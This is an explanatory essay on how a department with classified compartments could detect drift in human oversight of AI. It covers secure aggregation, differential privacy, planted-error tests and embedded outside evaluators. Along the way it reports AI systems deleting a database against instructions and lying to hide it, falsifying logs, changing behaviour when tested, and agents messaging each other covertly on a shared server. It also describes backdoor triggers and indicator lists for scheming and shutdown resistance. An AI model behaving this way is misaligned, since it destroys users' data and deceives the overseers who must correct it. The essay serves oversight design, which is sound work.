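Secrecy hardly features in this account. The leader of an F-16 squadron had tracked down the helicopters' flight schedules because his planes sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters, but the leader of the F-15 squadron hadn't because his planes never flew that low. A reorganization in 1991 had also eliminated the position responsible for coordinating the Army and the Air Force, without replacing it.

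The commander of the whole operation had an unusually wide view. He flew with the F-16 squadron, whose daily briefings included the helicopter schedules, and he often rode in the helicopters, which the radar crew seemed to be tracking well. He wrongly assumed that every squadron got the same schedules. A cross-compartment reviewer who visited only a few well-run programs could also wrongly assume that the others were run the same way.

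Snook and Leveson's team disagree about how much bad luck contributed to the accident. Snook thinks a broken computer terminal interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and her coauthors reply that controllers normally didn't hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side. If they are right, a working terminal might not have prevented the accident, and the accident is a better example of drift. According to testimony that Leveson and her coauthors cite, helicopter pilots had also complained six months before the accident that fighters kept locking radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots.

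### How dividing the work hides it

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's structure, including its relations with regulators, keeps people from knowing and understanding what happens in the workplace. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because people work in separate units and places, use technical language that others don't follow, and write summaries that leave things out. Wider sharing can make the problem worse. If a rule sends every report to everyone, the reports pile up and many go unread.

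Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through rubber seals, called O-rings, in one of the booster rockets. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at liftoff, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The trouble had started about nine years before. Boosters often came back from flights damaged. Each time, engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk, then analyzed it and reclassified it as acceptable. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". Most flights had no booster damage, and when there was some, engineers could usually find a local cause and fix it. She thinks that if all the changes had come at once, the signal would have been clear enough to challenge the engineers' belief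 that the risk was acceptable. A team that explains each month's fall in overrides separately, first by an easy workload and then by a new colleague, could miss drift in the same way.

NASA had tried to guard against this. Before every launch, it held a review open to all parts of the organization, in which outsiders challenged the engineers' risk assessments. Everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem, as Vaughan reports in *System Effects*. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers relied on the engineers responsible for each part to explain it. They could question the engineers' analysis, but they weren't close enough to the work to produce their own, so they kept approving a risk that they might have stopped.

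After the accident, NASA began recording all anomalies and tracking them over time. But it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of foam struck it. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and engineers had repeatedly judged that it was safe to keep flying. Vaughan finds the same pattern in both accidents. She adds that NASA's internal safety staff got their funding from the organization they were supposed to check, and that its external safety panel visited too rarely.

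This is strong evidence that an organization without need-to-know rules can drift for years. It doesn't show that such rules would have made no difference. The engineers who objected to the Challenger launch saw the danger in time, but their managers overruled them. Under need-to-know rules, those engineers might not have seen the data on earlier flights.

### The pieces of the Christmas Day plot

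Unlike the helicopter units and NASA, American counterterrorism had a central office whose main job was to combine secrets. Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to bring together everything the government knew about terrorism. On December 25, 2009, a 23-year-old Nigerian, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to set off a bomb on an airliner approaching Detroit. American officials had already met his father, and embassy officials in Nigeria had recommended barring Abdulmutallab from flights. The agencies also had other reports that partly identified him, but nobody connected them.

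The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. At least three were problems of sharing or access. The CIA didn't send some reports to all the CIA offices that needed them, and it didn't send out another key report until after the attack. An FBI analyst couldn't open relevant files because her computer profile was set up wrongly. Most of the other failures concerned what people did with information they had or could have found. For example, a CIA office searched for the attacker's name too narrowly, and analysts were concentrating on threats inside Yemen.

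The committee concluded that the center had "the responsibility and the capability" to connect the reports. Two of its members, Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, added that both the center and the CIA had access to all the relevant reporting. The center told the committee that no agency was solely responsible for connecting the reports. Its staff tracked only the most serious threats in their daily reports, and its watchlisting office processed the names it received without looking for more information about them.

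The director of national intelligence contrasted the plot with the September 11 attacks, saying that this time agencies had shared their intelligence but hadn't understood it. Chambliss and Burr rejected the contrast, because investigators had found some of the same systemic faults after 2001, including poor technology. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wanted to give more analysts access to certain counterterrorism information, but a separate panel that reviewed the failure disagreed that wider access would help.

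Some arithmetic shows why access may not be enough. Suppose 25 compartments hold 200 reports each, and the important clue is a link between two reports. The number of possible pairs is

$$\frac{5{,}000 \times 4{,}999}{2} \approx 12.5 \text{ million}$$

About 96% of these pairs combine reports from different compartments, so strict need-to-know rules would bar anyone from comparing them. Merging the compartments would allow anyone to compare all the pairs, but at one second per pair, this would take one person 145 days of nonstop work. Analysts told the committee that they had struggled to search so much material alongside their daily work, and the reports were spread over several databases.

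Drift can be easier to find than a plot, because a reviewer can often add up counts without comparing individual reports. But she has to know which counts to add. The committee also warned about hindsight, because the reports on Abdulmutallab were among thousands of others. A reviewer looking for drift wouldn't have a suspect's name to search for afterwards.

### What groups do with facts they may share

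In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether people pool what they know when nothing prevents them. Groups of four students had to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, which made him the best overall. In some groups, every student read all twelve points. In others, each student read all four bad points but only two of the good ones. Each student got a different two, so the group together still had all twelve points.

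When everyone had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. Fewer than a quarter did when the good points were split up, although the students could have shared everything they had read. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. *Process gains in group decision making* describes it as a task in which a group could do better than its individual members.

Chance explains part of the result. If each person has a probability *p* of bringing up a fact they know, the probability that someone brings up a fact known to *k* people is

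$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 0.3, a fact known to all four students comes up 76% of the time, while a fact known to only one comes up 30% of the time. People also tend to defend the choice they favored before the discussion, and in the split groups that choice was based on incomplete information.

In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large effect. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups did better when they discussed more of the unshared facts. Whether people talked face to face or through a computer made no clear difference, so connecting programs by a better network might not help much.

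These were mostly short laboratory exercises with one right answer and little at stake for the members. Professionals who work together for years may learn who knows what. But Donovan's *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness* describes the same habit in groups whose members have different expertise.

Suppose the department now lets the satellite analyst and the flight planner from the earlier example discuss their work in the car. Both know the model is fast and their bosses like it, so they will probably talk about that. The analyst also knows that her team missed three errors that somebody planted last month, and the planner knows that nobody on his team can draw up a schedule by hand anymore. Each may leave this out because it seems embarrassing and specific to their own team, and both may come away more confident in the model.

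Groups can improve on this. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) identifies two things to get right: how intensively a group discusses and processes its information, and how biased it is in doing so. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that appointed a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the facts are harder to piece together. These remedies change what people do with their information, so they wouldn't help people who aren't allowed to exchange it.

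### What wider access has cost

The push to share more after September 11 also made large leaks easier. The State Department made many of its diplomatic cables available on a Secret network that the military used. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks more than 250,000 of these cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department then cut the network's access to its cable database, so other analysts lost information they may have needed.

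Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that the unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings gave them more classified information than they needed and made it less clear when to question someone's need to know. Several colleagues had seen Teixeira looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, and a few knew enough to report him to security officials but chose not to.

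Wider access wasn't the only cause of either leak, since better supervision and limits on copying files might have stopped both. But it determined how much each of them could take. It also increases the number of people who might leak. If each reader has a chance *q* of leaking in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose one reader in 100,000 leaks each year. The chance of a leak in a given year is then 0.1% with 100 readers and more than 99% with 500,000. A department needs only a few people who can combine the records to see a slow change across programs. Removing compartments would give everybody access, and most of the extra readers would add to the risk of a leak without looking for drift.

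### Walls that contain a faulty AI

Compartments can also limit the damage from an AI that malfunctions or pursues goals its operators didn't intend. If the satellite program's model can open only satellite files, it can't alter flight schedules or copy them to an intruder. If a model confined to one program obeys instructions that an enemy hid in a document, it can misuse only that program's tools, and models elsewhere won't read any false notes it writes. Coordination is also harder for copies that can't communicate.

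How much this helps depends on what the programs still have in common. Suppose each of 25 programs has a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that corrupts everything the AI can reach:

| Arrangement | Chance of any damage in a year | Chance that all 25 programs are damaged | Average number damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate programs that fail independently | 22% | almost zero | 0.25 |
| Connected programs, where any failure reaches all of them | 22% | 22% | 5.6 |
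| Separate programs whose models share one flaw that strikes them all at once | 1% | 1% | 0.25 |

Separating the programs cuts the average damage from 5.6 programs to 0.25. If the models share a flaw, the average remains low, but the department has no damage in most years and loses everything in one year out of 100. For an army that must keep working during a war, that could be worse than losing one program every few years. Separation doesn't prevent this, because each program's model already has the flaw. It also doesn't help if a supplier sends a bad update to all the programs, or if someone has secretly trained the model to misbehave when it reads a certain phrase.

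Shared tools can also undo the separation. Programs with their own files and staff may still use the same login system, software server or memory for their AI agents, and a failure can then spread from one program to another. For example, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents left each other messages on a common software server before the Hugging Face break-in. A department that wants the benefit of compartments therefore has to check what connects them, including equipment it considers routine.

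A barrier that contains a failure between programs can also keep other programs from learning about it. If the satellite program discovers that its model falsifies log entries, the flight program should check its own copy of the model that day, but it can't if the discovery is secret. This is a good reason for programs to share warnings, but not to share the models themselves.

### Is permission still necessary?

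Access to information still mattered in these cases. Somebody had to compare the instructions for the fighters and the helicopters to see that their crews couldn't talk to each other. The Christmas Day plot became clear only when investigators put together reports from different offices. Similarly, the managers in the earlier examples couldn't tell from their own records that work was moving to a more automated program, or that other programs were drifting too.

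Outsiders can sometimes infer a hidden problem, as the foreign analysts did after Chernobyl, and an insider can break the rules. But an insider who follows the rules can see the whole only with permission to combine records. Even if a department merged all its compartments, someone would still have to measure what share of its decisions people make and find earlier figures to compare it with.

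## Can the whole be watched without breaking need-to-know?

A department can look for drift across its compartments without letting everyone read everything, because many of the tests need only a few numbers from each program. The options range from requiring a single yes-or-no report each month to giving one person permission to open any file.

### A yes or no from each compartment

In the earlier example, the share of out-of-scope actions in 25 compartments rises from 2.0% to 2.5%. Suppose each compartment's security officer sends a central office one word a month, "yes" if the compartment's rate was above 2.0% and "no" if it wasn't. In a normal month, about half the compartments are above 2.0% by chance, so 12 or 13 officers answer yes. After the rise, each officer has an 84% chance of answering yes, so about 21 do.

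If the office raises an alarm at 21 or more, the chance of a false alarm in a normal month is

$$\sum_{k=21}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{25} = \frac{15{,}276}{33{,}554{,}432} \approx 0.05\%$$

The office would catch the shift about 65% of the time in one month. If it waited two months and raised an alarm at 37 of the 50 answers, it would catch the shift about 98% of the time. (With exact counts, about 11 officers answer yes by chance and 20 after the shift, so an alarm at 20 works about as well.)

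The pooled test on full counts has a 99% chance of detecting the shift in one month, so the officers' yes-or-no answers lose surprisingly little. For small shifts, knowing only whether a count is above its baseline preserves about 64% (2/π) of the information in the count.

Engineers have studied this problem for decades. Tenney and Sandell's *Detection with Distributed Sensors* (1981) extended the statistical theory of detection to sensors in separate places. Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* sets out the standard version, in which each sensor sends one of a few possible messages to a "fusion center" that makes the decision. Tsitsiklis warns that the best messages for the center may be very poor as the sensors' individual verdicts. Here, an officer who answers yes in half of all normal months would be useless as an alarm for her own program. If the officers instead answered yes only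 when their own program's alarm went off, and the office acted on two or more yeses, false alarms would be about as rare, but the office would catch the shift only 26% of the time.

Two later results suit a department with compartments. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that with *M* possible explanations and many identical sensors, dividing the sensors into *M*(*M* − 1)/2 groups that each follow one rule is close to optimal. With two explanations, drift or no drift, that means one group, so every officer can have the same instructions. *Decentralized detection in sensor network architectures with feedback* proves that letting some sensors broadcast their one-bit messages to the rest doesn't make errors shrink faster as the number of sensors grows. So the officers probably lose little by not hearing one another's answers, although 25 officers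 is not a very large number.

Most of this theory assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, an assumption Tsitsiklis admits can be restrictive. If a busy season moves every compartment's rate up or down together, typically by 0.2 points, false alarms become far more common, occurring in about one month in 22.

The officers' answers would also miss several kinds of change. If the rate jumps to 5% in one compartment, its officer says yes, but she already does that half the time. If work moves to a more automated program, no officer's answer changes. But the answers reveal very little about any mission, and the office can set a more sensitive alarm if the alarm only prompts a closer look. An alarm at 18 yeses would have a 97% chance of catching the shift in a month, with a false alarm about once every four years.

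### Totals that hide their parts

Secure aggregation lets programs add up their figures without anyone seeing the individual ones. Suppose three programs have 20, 31 and 24 out-of-scope actions. Each pair of programs agrees on a secret random number between 0 and 999. One program adds it to its count and the other subtracts it, with the arithmetic wrapping around at 1,000.

| Program | Count | Secret numbers | What it sends |
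|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | + 570 + 312 | 902 |
| B | 31 | − 570 + 845 | 306 |
| C | 24 | − 312 − 845 | 867 |

The central office adds 902, 306 and 867 to get 2,075, which wraps to 75, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel out. Program A's 902 doesn't help the office guess A's count, since a random number could have turned any count into 902. As in Shamir's secret sharing, a single part reveals nothing about the secret, which here is a program's count. Two of the three programs could still work out the third's count by subtracting their own from the total, so the method needs more programs than are likely to conspire.

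The pooled test needs only the total. The office can also detect a change in where the work goes by collecting two totals, one for all decisions and one for decisions that people made. In the earlier example of two programs, the human total would fall from 740 to 260 out of every 1,000 decisions. In a larger group, no program would have to disclose its size.

Secure aggregation even helps with shifts that offset each other. The test for those adds up each compartment's squared distance from its normal rate, which seemed to require a separate figure from every compartment. But each officer can calculate her own squared distance and submit it in masked form. The chances of an alarm in one month are then:

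| Change | Yes or no | Total count | Total of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rises to 2.5% everywhere | 65% | 99% | 74% |
| Rate jumps to 5% in one compartment | under 0.1% | 5% | 81% |
| Rate rises to 2.5% in 12 and falls to 1.5% in 12 | almost zero | 0.1% | 56% |

The office can run both totals every month and accept slightly more false alarms. It still won't know where a problem is, so it will have to ask all 25 programs what changed.

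A total can also expose one of its parts. Suppose the office gets March's total for all 25 programs and later, after one withdraws, for the other 24. The difference is the missing program's exact count. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to a total before release. A method *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of records *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of results *S*,

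$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller ε gives more protection. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing a single AI action changes the probability of any result by at most about 11%. The usual method adds noise with a typical size of 14 actions, which lowers the pooled test's chance of catching the shift from 99% to about 91%. That reduction seems acceptable if the secret is a single unusual action.

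Hiding a whole program's count is much harder. Even with weaker protection (ε = 1) and a cap of 50 out-of-scope actions per program, the typical noise would be about 70 actions, and the chance of detecting the drift would fall to about 1%. The drift adds only 125 actions, so noise large enough to hide a program also hides most of the drift. The same noise would hardly matter across thousands of programs, so the method suits a census better than a department with 25 programs. Repeated releases also weaken the protection, since 12 monthly totals at ε = 0.1 can add up to an ε of 1.2 for a record that affects all of them.

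Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, does something similar with text. One AI model summarizes each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and analysts see only the descriptions of the rest. Anthropic said it used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, which was visible only across many conversations because no single one broke its rules.

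Clio lacks the mathematical guarantee that differential privacy provides, and discarding small groups could remove the rare cases a reviewer most needs. In secret work, the group descriptions are a bigger problem, because a name like "labeling mobile missile launchers" reveals the mission. A department would have to run such a system inside each compartment and group conversations by how people use the AI (for example, "accepts a long answer without changes") instead of by subject.

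### The same tests in every compartment

Totals of daily work vary with the work itself. A department could instead write one set of unclassified test cases, have every program run them on its own copy of the model, and collect only the scores. This would measure *d*, the share of answers that have changed, in each program, even if its copy has learned from secret data and outsiders may not access it.

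Programs can test their staff too, by planting known errors in the AI's work and recording how many people catch. Suppose each program plants 20 errors a month, and the share caught falls from 80% to 70%. In one program, that is 14 caught errors instead of 16, only 1.1 standard errors below normal. Across 25 programs, the same drop is 5.6 standard errors, which is almost certainly not chance. Airport security already uses this method. Software adds pictures of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A military program would need someone ready to remove each planted error before anybody acted on it.

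Of the measures so far, the planted errors come closest to measuring whether people still check the AI. However, staff may learn to spot them and check everything else less carefully. Similarly, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that some AI systems change their behavior when they detect a test. Unclassified cases may also be too easy or too unlike the real work.

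Scores can also be sensitive. If an enemy learned that the satellite program does badly on cloudy images, it would know when to move its launchers. The programs could avoid this by reporting only each score's change since the first test.

### Incident reports without the mission

Some problems don't fit into a score, and aviation shows how people can share them without saying who was involved. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach clearance near Washington and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died.

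NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the American aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA staff may call them with questions before removing names and other identifying details. The regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. People probably trust the system in large part because NASA can't punish anyone.

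Suppose the satellite analyst reports that the model opened a targeting database while it was labeling launchers at a named base. Someone cleared for her program could rewrite this as: "A model with an image-labeling task used a tool unrelated to the task. A user noticed by chance after three weeks." The flight planner's team could then check their own copy of the model for the same behavior without learning anything about launchers. Intelligence agencies already do something similar with "tearline" versions of reports, which leave out the source so that more people can read them.

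The person who edits the report has to know which details matter. If she removes the model's version number to be safe, the other programs won't know whether the warning applies to them. With only a few programs, readers may also guess where a report came from. NASA warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is because they are voluntary. People report events that surprise them, so a team that has slowly stopped checking its AI will probably have nothing to report.

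### A reviewer who may look inside

Some questions can only be answered by someone who can open the files. Inspectors general are an obvious choice, and a small technical team could work for them all year, not just during investigations. The team would hold the totals and scores, and would get detailed records from a program only when an alarm or incident report justified it. Ten people would be enough to start. The team would also need people who understand the law and the missions, as the NSA's 2009 review did.

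Such a team could borrow from a plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026. Each leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent "employee-like access" to check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

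Anthropic acted first. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to have technical expertise and no equity in the company.

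OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four groups. Each has a narrow job, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. For example, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will focus on OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo may speak to, and can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or trade secrets. Many safety researchers think this falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

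Neither program appears to reach classified work. The evaluators mainly study how the companies train, test and internally use their models, while drift in a secret program would show up in how a customer uses them. An analyst's prompts to Claude on a classified network are customer data, which METR may not see at Anthropic. They are also secret, so METR's staff would need clearances and a need to know, neither of which the company can grant. OpenAI's exception for security risks could easily cover the same material. An evaluator might still find a fault during training that affects every copy, including classified ones, which would be valuable, but she wouldn't learn whether people in the satellite program still read the model's answers.

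The rules on publication are more useful as a model for secret work. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions, and METR may say publicly when it disagrees with one. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A cleared reviewer could do the same for a congressional committee whose members lack access to a program. She could tell them that she had found a problem and that her conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see. They would have to trust her conclusion, but they would know what evidence to demand.

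Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The terms do let Apollo disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A similar rule requiring someone to confirm each important statement or openly decline to might have exposed the NSA's false description of its alert list.

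The experiment also shows how access tends to shrink. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving the full employee-like access they promised because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. A secret program has stronger reasons to hold back, so a department would do well to put the reviewer's access in writing before she asks for anything the program may want to withhold.

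### What would the reviewer look for?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology, offer a starting list. They borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which behavior would be a warning, which they call an indicator, and then look for documented cases, which they call indications. The list has seven indicators:

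- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating users or operators
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drifting slowly away from safe or truthful behavior

Unauthorized access is easier to check for than drift. It produces unusual network connections or requests for permissions, which existing security logs may already record, while drift may appear only as subtle shifts in reasoning, truthfulness or compliance with safety rules.

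The list comes with six warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a breakdown of control. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems that people use. Level 3 requires several incidents with a consistent pattern across different deployments. Suppose the model oversteps in the same way once in each of ten secret programs. Each program manager would correctly report an isolated incident, and only someone who could compare all ten reports would know that the department had reached level 3. Stripped incident reports might be enough for that comparison if they use the same categories.

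Some cases don't clearly fit one level. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the damage, and falsely told the user that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three of their indicators in this case. That fits part of their description of level 4, but an isolated incident also fits level 2. A department would have to decide beforehand how to classify such cases, or people would probably choose the lower level.

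A bigger gap is that all seven indicators describe the AI. The paper distinguishes losing control *of* AI, when a system escapes its limits, from losing control *to* AI, when people gradually hand over their authority. A team could approve everything a perfectly honest model produces and stay at level 0 forever. To detect the second kind, the reviewer would have to add measures of people, such as the share of decisions they make, how many planted errors they catch, and how well they perform with the AI switched off.

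### How watching could go wrong

Combined data can reveal a secret that no single record does. In January 2018, an Australian student pointed out that the fitness company Strava's public map of exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases in countries such as Syria. The map combined users' data without naming anyone, but soldiers had been jogging around their bases. Figures for a department's total AI activity could similarly give away an operation if they jumped the week before it.

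The department can classify the totals and show them only to the reviewers, which the rule on compilations would probably require anyway. It can also delay the totals by a month or two, which does little harm when the drift takes years. With more elaborate cryptography, the programs can compute whether the total is above the alarm limit without revealing the total. This objection is therefore a good reason to limit who sees the results, but a weak reason not to collect them.

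Measures chosen in advance may miss a change nobody foresaw, and this worry is harder to answer. For instance, OpenAI's count of unauthorized messages stayed level while the serious ones multiplied. Staff may also change what they do to improve a measure once they know it matters. If managers want people to make a high share of decisions, a planner can change one digit in each schedule and count the decision as his own.

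A partial remedy is for the reviewer to read raw records at random. Suppose some strange new pattern appears in 1% of sessions. If she reads 12 sessions from each of the 25 compartments, 300 in all, the chance that she sees at least one example is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

A reviewer who reads the secret material may not recognize a problem nobody foresaw, but she could at least be surprised by it. A fixed set of counts doesn't allow for that, so a department that wants protection against unforeseen problems has to let someone read real secrets as well as collect totals.

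A reviewer with that much access would be an excellent target for spies. In 2015, the US government's personnel office disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The records were so useful partly because the government kept them together. The reviewer would also gain power over the people she reviews, because she could learn which programs are failing and which managers have something to hide. A department head could use her findings to punish rivals.

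Shamir's method could limit both dangers. The department could encrypt the detailed records and split each key among five officials in different offices, so that any three together can open a compartment's files for the reviewer. She would keep only totals and scores on her own system, and neither a thief nor an ambitious department head could get the detailed records by controlling one person. Officials should have to explain a refusal in writing, because any three could otherwise block every review by refusing.

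Finally, a warning does little good if nobody has to act on it. METR can publish its findings about Anthropic, and bad publicity gives the company a reason to respond. A reviewer of secret programs usually can't publish, so she needs other leverage. Inspectors general already have some under American law. When one reports a particularly serious problem to the head of an agency, the head must send the report to Congress within seven days. This is another reason to place the technical team under an inspector general instead of the office that promotes AI.

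Congress would often act too slowly to help one program, so the department should also decide in advance what happens when an alarm goes off. For example, if a team catches fewer than 60% of its planted errors two months in a row, a second person might have to check every decision until the figure recovers. If program managers could waive that rule whenever they were busy, many probably would, and busy teams are the most likely to have stopped checking.
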